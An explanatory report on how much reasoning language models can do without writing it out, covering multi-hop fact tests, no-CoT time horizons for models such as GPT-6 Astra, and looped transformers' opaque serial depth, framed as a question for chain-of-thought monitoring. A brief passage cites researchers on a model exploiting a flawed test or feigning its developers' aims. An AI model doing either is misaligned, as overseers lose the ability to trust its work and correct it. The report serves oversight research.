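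Balesni and colleagues suggested that training on a fact teaches the model to output the bridge as an answer, which may not be the form required to look up another fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi taught the models altered facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51–54% on the same chains with the original facts.

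Shi then recorded a model's internal values as it read the new country's name in a neutral sentence, and copied them into the two-hop question at the words that stood for the country. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. The model could already do the second hop, but ordinary training had left the input to that hop closer to the old country than to the new one.

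Low scores on newly taught facts are therefore weak evidence about how well a model links facts from its original training. But Shi's result covers only bridges that the model already knew. In the test with invented couples, the bridge was a new person, and the complete failure there has no proven explanation.

### Two, three and four hops

The January 2026 test of Gemini 3 Pro used facts that models already know, and its evaluator tried to prevent shortcuts by linking unrelated facts through numbers. Every chain includes a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number leads to something unrelated, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Further hops lead to the state's motto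 or flower, or to the day of the month on which the winner was born. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the state that was Nth to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

Few texts mention Pushkin's death and a state flower together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the pair. To limit guessing, the evaluator chose question types where always giving the most common answer would score under 5%, and applied the same rule to the intermediate numbers in the chains. The test also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", which appear with the person's name so often that identifying the person hardly counts as a hop.

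Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full chains when it could reason, so almost none of its failures when it had to answer immediately came from missing facts or badly written questions. The table gives scores for three other models, each with the prompt that worked best for it, which could include filler tokens or repeat the question. The last column squares the two-hop score to give a rough prediction of the three-hop score. A two-hop question has one link between facts and a three-hop question has two, so the prediction would hold if every link had the same independent chance of success.

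| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Three hops, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | 36% |

GPT-4's three-hop score is low enough to come entirely from guessing. Gemini's is close to the prediction, but the prediction for four hops is about 22%, and Gemini and all the other models scored at or near chance on those questions. Running out of layers before the end of the chain could explain such a sudden failure.

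The facts themselves could also be responsible. A four-hop question needs a second number partway through, and the evaluator's templates could get it only from the day of the month an award winner was born or the number of counties in a state. Opus 4.5 gives these facts correctly when asked directly, but they are obscure, and a model may need more layers to retrieve an obscure fact than a famous one.

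Gemini's lead over Opus 4 also depends on the choice of facts. When the evaluator kept only two-hop questions about better-known facts, those ending in a state or an element, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. The evaluator tentatively attributes this to Gemini being unusually good at recalling award winners, which the smaller set leaves out. Newer models weren't always better, as Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5.

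### Adding facts instead of chaining them

A model can recall several facts at the same time if none depends on another. The evaluator tested this with sums, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of two-fact sums right when the prompt repeated each question, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right when the prompt included filler text.

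In a second set of questions, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. This adds one easy look-up, which the model can't begin until it has the sum. Opus 4.5 scored 7.3% and Gemini 36.0%, both more than 50 points lower than on the first set. The two sets don't use exactly the same facts, but such a large drop is hard to explain without the extra step.

Recalling facts in parallel has limits too. The evaluator found that models were clearly better at adding several facts than at chaining the same number of facts, but by less than expected. When Gemini had six facts to add, the total was typically close to 300. It often missed the exact total but came within 10 of it in 75% of cases, so it had evidently retrieved most of the facts and lost some precision in adding them up.

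The outcomes of two forecasts also depended on whether a model had to look up a fact using the sum it had just calculated. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He set up two questions on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on predictions. The first was whether a model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death by 2026. The second was whether it could name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

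To pass the easier question on Manifold Markets' *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, a model must answer correctly without written working or example questions of the same kind. It must do so at temperature zero, the setting that removes randomness. Traders at one point put the chance of success at 49%. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in late 2025, each gave the right answer in all 128 attempts at a temperature of 1. Gemini had twenty example questions in its prompt, which the terms forbid, but Opus 4.5 had none. Given its results at temperature 1, Opus 4.5 would almost certainly also be right at temperature zero, so Gao's prediction failed on this question.

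The harder question is less settled. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed it in all 128 attempts. Gemini got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. But if the terms are the same as for the easier question, the model has to answer at temperature zero, and at that setting Gemini reasoned before answering under the evaluator's usual prompt. The evaluator thought both questions should resolve to yes. In September 2026, one of the two was still open, and traders gave it a 68% chance of resolving to yes.

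### Astra on longer chains

That September, another tester wrote 24 multi-step questions by hand and asked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to answer them immediately. Each model answered every question at least 20 times, for 540 answers per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

Four of the questions use the same chain and differ only in how they describe a city. The city's international airport is named after an inventor, and the model has to count the letters in that person's surname and name the element with that atomic number. In the table, counting the letters is one hop.

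| Description of the city | Hops | Samples per model | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 4 | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20 | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the fall from 62% to 20% is too large to be chance. Astra surely knows a fact as famous as Einstein's birthplace, and everything after it is the same as in the five-hop version. The likely obstacle is fitting in one more step before the answer.

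Extra hops don't always lower accuracy. Another question asked for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the first three letters of the grain used to make sake. Astra always answered correctly, and Sol never did. A longer version identified the drink by its country of origin, and the country by its flag. Astra was again right every time, and Sol was right 5% of the time. The country, the drink and the grain appear together in many texts, so a model could skip straight from the flag to the grain, just as it could from Nobel to Stockholm.

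The tester roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol, and tentatively attributes the difference to recurrent depth. The evidence for exact limits is weak. Sampling one question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but not how it would do on similar ones, so the 540 samples amount to 24 observations. The tester didn't screen the questions for shortcuts or check that each model knew every fact in them. The four airport questions are also among seven examples the tester chose as instructive, and Sol did badly on all seven. For these reasons, Astra's 62% on five hops isn't directly comparable with Gemini's near-chance score on four.

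The improvement over Sol is still hard to dismiss. The tester invented many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them with their answers in training. Hidden reasoning is also an unlikely explanation, because a model that could write out its steps should have had little trouble with the six-hop chain. Both models also scored 0% at deciphering a short coded message.

These results also show that the time a person needs to answer a question is only loosely related to how hard it is for a model to answer immediately. The tester guesses that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes for any of the chains that Astra missed. Yet on competition mathematics, the UK government's testers put Astra's 50% time horizon at about half an hour, meaning that it solves about half of the problems that take people that long.

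### Looking facts up in the prompt

Models link facts much more easily when the prompt contains those facts. In one version of the January test, the evaluator added a table for each hop, such as a list of every Nobel laureate in physics by year. When the prompt repeated the question and tables several times, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. When models had to recall the facts from memory, none in that test did clearly better than chance on four hops.

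Small models do poorly even on this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test made up of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

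The look-up task is now too easy for the strongest models. On 1,000 look-up questions in the 37-benchmark test, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, Astra made no mistakes even on chains of ten hops, about twice as many hops as it seems to manage from memory.

Two differences could account for this. When the facts are in the prompt, the model only has to match one entry to the next, without retrieving anything from its parameters. It may also need fewer than ten steps in a row. If A leads to B, B to C and so on, the first round of computation can connect every entry to the one two places further on, the second can reach four places and the third eight, so four rounds are enough for ten hops. A model working from memory can't easily do this, because each fact determines which one it has to retrieve next. It is unknown whether Astra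 uses this shortcut.

For overseeing AI agents, the ability to look up facts in the prompt may be more relevant, because an agent usually has files, instructions and earlier results in its context. Balesni and colleagues point out that the facts a model would need to exploit a flawed test, or to pretend to share its developers' aims, may also be in its context or be easy for it to recall, unlike the trivia in multi-hop questions. They recommend measuring the risk directly by having agents carry out whole tasks while another model monitors their chain of thought.

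## How fast has the baseline risen across many kinds of task?

Mathematics and chains of facts are a small part of what people ask language models to do. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study that used data from 2019 to April 2026, introduced a broader collection of benchmarks that require immediate answers. The collection also covers logic puzzles, chess, computer code, stories about people's beliefs and unfamiliar languages, and includes several benchmarks related to the oversight of AI systems. On 7 September, four days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the same researchers ran 37 of the benchmarks on the new model and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*.

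### The trend up to GPT-5.5

Before Astra, the no-CoT time horizon doubled about once a year, according to the tester who wrote the 24 multi-step questions described earlier. The forecasts in *Think Fast* imply a similar pace. Its median prediction was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. That is 2.1 doublings in two or three years, depending on how one reads the dates.

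GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes. Halving that once for every year before April 2026 gives about 47 seconds for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 3 seconds for GPT-3 in May 2020. These extrapolations fit the older scores fairly well. GPT-4o solved more than half of the grade-school word problems, which might take an adult a minute each, and GPT-3 was reliable only on sums that take a few seconds.

The estimate for GPT-5.5 is very rough, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The top of that range is 74 times the bottom, a little over six doublings, which would take about six years at the earlier rate of progress.

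GPT-5.5's scores on the individual tests help explain why the interval is so wide. The model got 100% on arithmetic and 99% on questions about everyday physics, but 44% on causal reasoning, 4% on a programming test called Hash, and 3% on both KenKen and logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what or lives where. Many of these puzzles take a person only a few minutes. When scores are this uneven, a single horizon depends heavily on which tests are in the collection.

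### Astra's scores

Astra scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 29 of the 37 benchmarks, the same on four and lower on four. The average gain was 19.5 percentage points and the median gain 12. The four losses are small enough to be due to chance. The largest, 13 points, amounts to about five answers on a 36-question test.

This table leaves out mathematics and science, whose scores appear in an earlier section:

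| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 5,250 | 44% | 100% | over 99% |
| False-belief stories | 4,500 | 59% | 99% | 98% |
| Code-output prediction | 500 | 54% | 98% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 413 | 28% | 92% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 900 | 34% | 78% | 67% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 161 | 1% | 55% | 55% |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 700 | 3% | 35% | 33% |
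| KenKen | 219 | 3% | 15% | 12% |
| Sudoku | 534 | 25% | 31% | 8% |

In the classic false-belief story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The reader is then asked where Sally will look for it when she returns. To answer "the basket", the reader has to keep track of what Sally saw as well as where the marble is. Any recent model will have been trained on many copies of this story, so a test on which GPT-5.5 scored 59% presumably uses more complicated ones.

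Predicting a program's output means following its instructions without running it. Suppose a program starts with x = 3 and replaces x with 2x + 1 three times. The values are 7, 15 and 31, each calculated from the one before. But the three rounds together turn x into 8x + 7, and a model that spots this can get to 31 in fewer steps. So you can't tell from a high score on such a test how many steps a model took in sequence.

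The two ARC-AGI benchmarks are puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Astra's gains here may come partly from the answer format. The testers class both benchmarks as short-answer tasks, but guessing among a few options would score well above GPT-5.5's 1% on ARC-AGI-2, so the model probably has to write out a whole grid. If so, it can use the cells it has already written to help with the next, as with other long answers, though both models had the same advantage.

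GPT-5.5's low scores on causal reasoning and false-belief stories also need some explanation. Tests of this kind often have two possible answers. If these do, GPT-5.5 was either guessing or making a consistent mistake, and a consistent mistake can come from misreading the instructions. Only Astra ran with the "recall mode" prompt. The different prompt probably matters little for competition mathematics, but it could account for more of the gain on a test where GPT-5.5 may have misunderstood the task. Rerunning GPT-5.5 with Astra's prompt would be an easy way to settle this.

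### Did Astra improve most on problems with many steps?

The testers conclude that Astra does much better on tasks that require serial reasoning, in which steps depend on each other. They name both ARC-AGI benchmarks, Hash, looking up chains of facts in the prompt, causal reasoning, false-belief stories and all six puzzle tests. Astra gained an average of 34 points on these twelve, compared with 13 on the other 25.

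That difference is largely because GPT-5.5 had more room to improve on the twelve serial tests, where it averaged 26%, than on the rest, where it averaged 72%. With every test counted equally, Astra's average error rate was 46% lower than GPT-5.5's on the serial tests and 45% lower on the others. The second group includes competition mathematics, which also needs dependent steps, but leaving it out only lowers the 45% to 43%.

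Astra clearly improved at serial tasks, but these scores don't show that it improved more at them than at other tasks. Its scores also varied widely among the tasks the testers listed as serial. It made almost no errors on causal reasoning but failed more than two thirds of the sudokus.

One possible reason is that some puzzles need more trial and error than others. In a hard sudoku, the solver often has to try a digit, follow the consequences and go back if they lead to a contradiction. A single forward pass leaves little room for going back. Many chess puzzles also involve searching ahead, but they are built around a limited number of recurring tactics, which a model can learn to recognise from the many games and puzzles in its training data. KenKen has fewer familiar patterns, and Astra's score on it is still only 15%. The published results don't test this explanation, and crosswords don't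 fully fit it. Astra's crossword score rose only from 14% to 24%, although solving a single clue depends more on recall and wordplay than on search.

Scores on the 37 tests rose by an average of 19.5 points, but the gains differed by subject. Scores on abstract reasoning, which includes ARC-AGI and the false-belief stories, rose by 50 points. Scores rose by 24 points on tests of language and strategy, 23 on puzzles, 15 on programming and computer security, and 14 on mathematics and science. On the nine tests related to oversight, they rose by 6. A collection with fewer abstract-reasoning tests would have shown a smaller average gain between the same two models.

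### A separate horizon for each test

Sixteen of the benchmarks have enough spread between easy and hard questions to give Astra a horizon of their own. These are nine of them, with the median of the bootstrap fits as the estimate:

| Test | Astra's accuracy | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KenKen | 15% | 15 seconds | 7 to 25 seconds |
| Tower of London | 70% | 17 seconds | 14 to 23 seconds |
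| Crosswords | 24% | 28 seconds | 23 to 34 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 35% | 1.6 minutes | 1.1 to 2.1 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 55% | 5.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| Writing shell commands | 85% | 13 minutes | 6.4 minutes to 4.2 hours |
| Linguistics puzzles | 52% | 32 minutes | 17 minutes to 1.5 hours |

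Higher accuracy doesn't always mean a longer horizon. Astra solves 70% of the Tower of London puzzles, but its horizon on them is 17 seconds because people solve them quickly. It solves 52% of the linguistics puzzles, which involve working out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples, but its horizon on those is about half an hour. People take a long time on these puzzles because they compare the examples one by one, whereas a transformer can compare many at once. The linguistics answers are also longer than a single token, which gives the model more forward passes.

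The longest of the sixteen horizons, 2.6 hours on one of the oversight tests, is about 600 times the shortest. An average over such a wide range describes few of the tests.

The write-up puts the median of Astra's usable horizons at 2 to 3 minutes, and the tester says to compare this with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes. That comparison is unfair to Astra, and would imply no progress between two models whose average accuracy differs by almost 20 points. Astra's median leaves out the 13 benchmarks on which its scores vary too little to fit a curve, including nearly all of its best results, while GPT-5.5's figure comes from a fit to all the short-answer tests together. The median also depends on which tests are included, since the bootstrap estimates give 1.6 minutes for the 13 usable short-answer tests and about 4 minutes for all 16.

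### One horizon for the whole collection

Fitting a single curve to the short-answer tests creates the opposite difficulty. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the collection has too few long tasks to show where its success runs out. The testers tried several ways around this:

| Benchmarks in the fit | 50% horizon, single fit | 50% horizon, bootstrap median | 95% interval | 80% horizon, single fit |
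|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 with short answers | 2.5 hours | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks | 60 seconds |
| The same, plus 10 invented | 18.7 minutes | 22.8 minutes | 8.2 minutes to 1.0 hour | 1.5 minutes |
| All 37 | 4.1 hours | 12.5 hours | 35 minutes to 1,157 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| All 37, plus 10 invented | 25.4 minutes | 31.8 minutes | 13 minutes to 1.3 hours | 1.8 minutes |

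The upper limit of 1,157 hours, about 48 days of nonstop work, is not a believable estimate of what Astra can do in a single pass. It comes from an almost flat curve. The testers discarded 6.6% of the bootstrap rounds on the 31 short-answer tests because the results varied too little to fit a curve.

Part of the flatness comes from mixing different kinds of test. Astra fails most KenKen puzzles, which are short, and solves most competition problems, many of which are long. If those were the only two tests, Astra would appear to do better on longer tasks. Within each test, success may still fall steeply as the questions get longer. The testers say they would ideally have a wider range in the time humans need for the questions within each benchmark, so that they could separate the effect of length from that of subject.

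Their main remedy was the ten invented benchmarks of 500 questions each, with human times from 2 to 96 hours and every question counted as a failure. They also tried dropping the benchmarks on which Astra's results don't vary from question to question, which gives a horizon of 9.2 minutes for the short-answer tests. They think this is probably too low, because it excludes the tests on which Astra did best. Overall, they put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes.

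Across the four fits in the table, the 50% horizon varies by a factor of 13, while the 80% horizon varies by less than a factor of two and stays under 2 minutes. Most of the questions people can answer in a minute or two are real ones that Astra attempted, so that part of the curve depends much less on how long tasks are treated. The 80% horizon is therefore safer for comparing Astra with later models on this collection, though its 95% intervals still run from a few seconds to about 5 minutes.

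### Can imaginary failures be evidence?

One commenter objected to the invented benchmarks. The commenter argued that if the fitted curve described Astra well, it would already predict the failures on those benchmarks, so adding them wouldn't change the answer. Because adding them does change it, the commenter asked what other evidence there was for assuming that Astra would fail them.

With a horizon of 2.5 hours and the slope from the same fit, the formula for the curve gives Astra a success rate of 52% on 2-hour tasks and 27% on 96-hour tasks, but the testers entered zero for both. Even the adjusted curve, which they fitted with the zeros included, gives 26% on 2-hour tasks and 4% on 96-hour tasks.

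In reply, the testers said that a curve fitted to mostly saturated tests isn't informative either. They find it implausible that a model could have a no-CoT horizon of something like 32 hours, and they point to Astra's low scores on much shorter tasks, such as sudoku and KenKen. Longer puzzles of the same kinds would presumably defeat it altogether. They also showed how the estimate changes with the number of invented benchmarks and with the human time at which the series starts. These are some of the resulting bootstrap medians:

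| Shortest invented task | 1 benchmark | 3 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 37 minutes | 18 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 39 minutes | 21 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 8 hours | 1.3 hours | 47 minutes | 28 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 60 minutes | 36 minutes | 28 minutes |

The median is 7.2 hours with no invented benchmarks. Adding one cuts it to between 1.1 and 1.6 hours, even though every benchmark has equal weight and one makes up only 3% of the total. Ten make up 24% and twenty make up 39%. The number of invented benchmarks matters more than their length. Going from one to twenty divides the horizon by between three and about five in every row, while moving the start from 1 hour to 32 hours at most roughly doubles it. The testers chose ten to balance the ten saturated benchmarks, and describe that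 choice as heuristic.

The commenter was not persuaded. Given the results on the longest real tasks, they would not be surprised if Astra solved 60% of new tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours. They would rather conclude that Astra has no well-defined no-CoT horizon, because its success doesn't fall with length as the curve assumes. They thought any horizon it did have would probably be above 8 minutes.

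It is reasonable to assume that a model will fail at tasks that take a person several days, because they almost certainly include long chains of dependent steps. That assumption has little support for tasks of 2 to 4 hours. An analyst might spend two hours checking a long contract for clauses that contradict each other, but most of that work consists of comparisons that a transformer can make in parallel. A model could not do two hours of long division without writing out its steps. Astra fails at some kinds of short task, such as KenKen, but that doesn't settle how it would do on long tasks of other kinds.

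Keeping only the safest zeros, those at 32 hours and above, gives medians between 28 minutes and 1.6 hours, somewhat longer than the testers' preferred range of 15 to 40 minutes. These medians may be too high, because the testers' bootstrap tends to lengthen the horizon of a model that solves most of the questions, as it seems to have done on competition mathematics.

The lower limit of the 95% interval is much more stable than the upper limit. It lies between 6 and 11 minutes in every combination the testers tried. Without any invented failures, it is 13 minutes. The upper limit ranges from 28 minutes to 219 hours and depends almost entirely on assumptions about tasks that Astra never attempted.

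### Ahead of the forecast

Astra appears to have passed the forecast for 2028, a horizon of 7 minutes, in September 2026. Even if its horizon is only 8 minutes, the bottom of the testers' range, it passed the forecast at least 16 months early. If the forecast rises steadily from 7 minutes in 2028 to 30 minutes at the end of the decade, it would reach Astra's estimated 18.7 minutes in 2029 or around the start of 2030, which would put Astra about three years ahead.

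At one doubling a year, GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes would have grown to about 4 minutes by September, but reaching 18.7 minutes took 2.6 doublings. The testers therefore say their estimate represents a significant increase in the rate of progress since *Think Fast*.

This comparison is uneven, however, because only Astra's figure includes the ten invented failures. Adding them to GPT-5.5's results would presumably have lowered its horizon too, making the growth larger than 2.6 doublings. Without any invented failures, the horizons are 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 hours for Astra, or 5.6 doublings, but Astra's figure then comes from a curve too flat to trust.

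Average accuracy offers a check that needs no horizon for Astra. Over the 37 tests, the average rose from 57% to 76%, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.5. If both models' success falls with task length at the same rate, the slope of that curve determines how much longer the horizon becomes:

- With the steeper of Astra's two short-answer slopes (−0.554), the horizon grows about fivefold, from 3 minutes to 15.
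- With the flatter slope (−0.276), it grows about 26-fold, to 77 minutes.

This calculation is crude because it treats 37 very different tests as one and doesn't correct for guessing. The steeper slope also depends on the invented failures. Still, the calculation suggests at least two doublings, and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30.9 minutes for competition mathematics lies between the two results.

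When the trend changed is less certain. The interval for GPT-5.5 runs up to 62 minutes, so that model may already have been past 7 minutes in April. The September test also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released between GPT-5.5 and Astra, so some of the improvement may have come with Sol. Other tests suggest that it came with Astra. AISI put Sol's horizon on competition mathematics at 3.6 minutes, and Sol did far worse than Astra on chains of facts.

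Another commenter asked whether the no-CoT horizon might reach a couple of hours within a year. At the old rate, a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes would double to 30 to 80 minutes by September 2027. Reaching two hours would require another jump, or a starting point near the top of the testers' range. Current tests could not measure a horizon that long, and the testers say reliable measurements will require new benchmarks with longer tasks.

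### Models from other companies

The September comparison covers two OpenAI models. It is difficult to extend to other companies' models because some of them are hard to stop from writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the multi-hop test of Gemini 3 Pro, found that even with twenty example questions in the prompt, Gemini models write out their reasoning much more often at some amounts of filler or repetition than at others. Redwood therefore left them out of its chart of how filler and repetition affect accuracy.

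Claude Opus 4.6 poses a similar problem, as the filler experiment described earlier showed. Discarding the replies that contain reasoning leaves a sample biased towards easy questions. Counting them as wrong avoids that bias but can make the model look worse than it is. If half of a model's replies contain reasoning, its score can't exceed 50%, however many questions it could have answered immediately.

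Astra, by contrast, almost always followed the instruction not to think. A ranking of companies by no-CoT accuracy would therefore partly measure how readily each model follows that instruction.

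## Why has the baseline risen, and why did it jump in 2026?

A model can get better at answering immediately because its developer made it larger, trained it better, or had it run some of its layers more than once. Size and training probably explain most of the rise up to GPT-5.5. Repeated layers became another possible explanation in September 2026, when the press reported that OpenAI had used them in GPT-6 Astra. Researchers disagree about how much of Astra's jump came from repeating layers.

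### Larger models

A developer can enlarge a model by adding layers or by making each layer bigger. Extra layers let the model do more steps in a row. Bigger layers let it do more work in parallel at each step and store more facts. If size were the main cause of the rise, no-CoT accuracy would increase with size among models trained in the same way, and accuracy on questions about obscure facts would rise along with accuracy on problems that need many steps.

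Larger models usually do better than smaller ones in the same family. When answering immediately, Llama 3.1 70B solved about twice as many grade-school word problems as the 8B version. But in the Llama 3 family, the share of two-hop questions that models got wrong despite knowing both facts stopped shrinking between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Depth grows much more slowly than size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound on opaque serial depth of 4,490 operations for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the bound rose only 2.6 times while the parameter count rose 27 times. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. This adds parameters without adding sequential steps, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that such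 models are probably shallower than models that use all their parameters for every token.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that the depth of openly available models has grown slowly in recent years. Extra layers can therefore explain only a modest part of the rise in those models. Larger size could still have helped in other ways, such as by improving recall of facts.

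### Better training

Training can raise the baseline without a larger model. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, solved slightly more GSM8K problems when answering immediately than PaLM 540B did in 2022, with less than a sixtieth of the parameters. The comparison is rough, because the Llama test left room for a short calculation and Llama may have seen some of the problems in training, but size can't explain why Llama caught up.

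If a model was using its layers badly, as GPT-3 seems to have done on sums with two operations, training can improve its immediate answers without adding depth. Training doesn't improve every skill equally, so if it were the main cause of the rise, scores would improve most on tasks that resemble the training problems, and a new model could get worse at something its developer had stopped training for.

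Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4 on multi-hop questions. Missing knowledge can't be the reason, because Opus 4.5 knew almost all the single facts. It may be a smaller model, or its training may have put more weight on written reasoning, so it had little need to learn to link facts without writing. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the two models' sizes and how Anthropic trained them. Either way, a model can be better overall but worse at linking facts immediately, and so get a lower no-CoT score.

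### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, sends each token through some of its layers more than once. Take an invented model with 60 layers that runs the middle 20 three times:

1. The list of numbers for a token goes through layers 1 to 20.
2. It goes through layers 21 to 40.
3. The output of layer 40 goes back into layer 21, and the list passes through layers 21 to 40 a second time, then a third.
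4. The list goes through layers 41 to 60, and the model produces its next token.

The token has gone through 20 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 100 layer steps, but the model stores weights for only 60 layers. The weights are the same on every pass, but the list of numbers now contains the previous pass's results, so a layer can do something new each time. The model writes nothing between passes, so a person reading its output can't see these intermediate results.

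Looping saves memory but not computation. The invented model needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 100 layers.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes and teaches about language model design, gives several examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 steps. Its developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Ouro-Thinking, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 steps. Some designs vary the number of passes, so that a difficult token gets more computation than an easy one. The idea of repeating layers dates back to a 2018 paper on "Universal Transformers".

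### The opaque serial depth of a looped model

In the formula from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, opaque serial depth, the longest computation before a model produces something readable, is roughly proportional to the number of layer steps. Each pass through a looped layer counts as a separate step because its result feeds into the next one. The invented model therefore has about 1.67 times (100/60) the opaque serial depth of an ordinary 60-layer model.

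An exact count requires a rule for what is readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people can understand. The rule excludes outputs the developer added that have no such meaning, such as raw lists of internal numbers, and ordinary words that the developer modified the model to use as a code for those lists. Later training with rewards doesn't change the count, even if it makes the chain of thought hard to follow. A company can therefore work out the depth before it trains a model, but the count doesn't measure whether people will understand what the model writes.

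An earlier version of this work, on the blog of Redwood Research, gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ number of layers × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

D is the length of the internal list for each token, T is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose D is 8,192 (2¹³) and T is 131,072 (2¹⁷). Each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations. The looped section has a depth of 20 × 86 = 1,720 operations per pass, or 5,160 for three passes, and the other 40 layers add 3,440.

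| Invented model | Layers stored | Layer steps per token | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 60 layers | 60 | 60 | 5,160 |
| Looped, middle 20 run three times | 60 | 100 | 8,600 |
| Ordinary, 100 layers | 100 | 100 | 8,600 |

These figures aren't comparable with the Gemma bounds, because Redwood's version allows more complicated single operations.

Writing a chain of thought doesn't raise the opaque depth. If the looped model writes 50 tokens of reasoning, it can do far more steps in total, but never more than 8,600 in a row without producing a readable token. The depth would be much greater if the model fed its internal lists back in as input instead of writing tokens. With 1,000 such hidden steps, even the ordinary 60-layer model would reach about 5.2 million.

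Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. A model that loops a few layers a few times stays within that range. But depth has grown so slowly that Redwood estimates doubling it through looping would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

The measure counts the longest sequence of operations, however little useful work that sequence does, which weakens it as an explanation of test scores. Redwood attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to this flaw in the definition, since most of the model's extra depth comes from operations that involve very little computation.

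### What studies of looping have found

Raschka also describes several studies that isolate the effect of looping by holding something else constant.

In *Beyond Parameters* (2025), looping a model without adding parameters hardly changed how much information it could memorise, while adding parameters increased it. In separate experiments, looping improved performance on multi-step mathematics. If these results also hold for much larger models, looping should help a model combine facts it already knows but shouldn't teach it new ones.

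*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) changed the number of loops in a model after training. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a stack of four layers between two opening and two closing layers, so 32 loops give 132 layer steps. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions, mostly stopped rising after about eight loops, while its scores on GSM8K and a programming test kept improving with more loops. The weights stayed the same, so the extra loops must have caused the improvement. But the model can also write out its reasoning, so the scores don't necessarily measure immediate answers.

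*SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models with about the same number of parameters and about the same computation per token. The looped models ran half of their layers twice. To offset the extra computation, they used shorter internal lists of numbers, and experts were added to restore the number of parameters. The paper estimates that a looped model needs 6.8% to 18% less training computation than an ordinary one to predict unseen text equally well.

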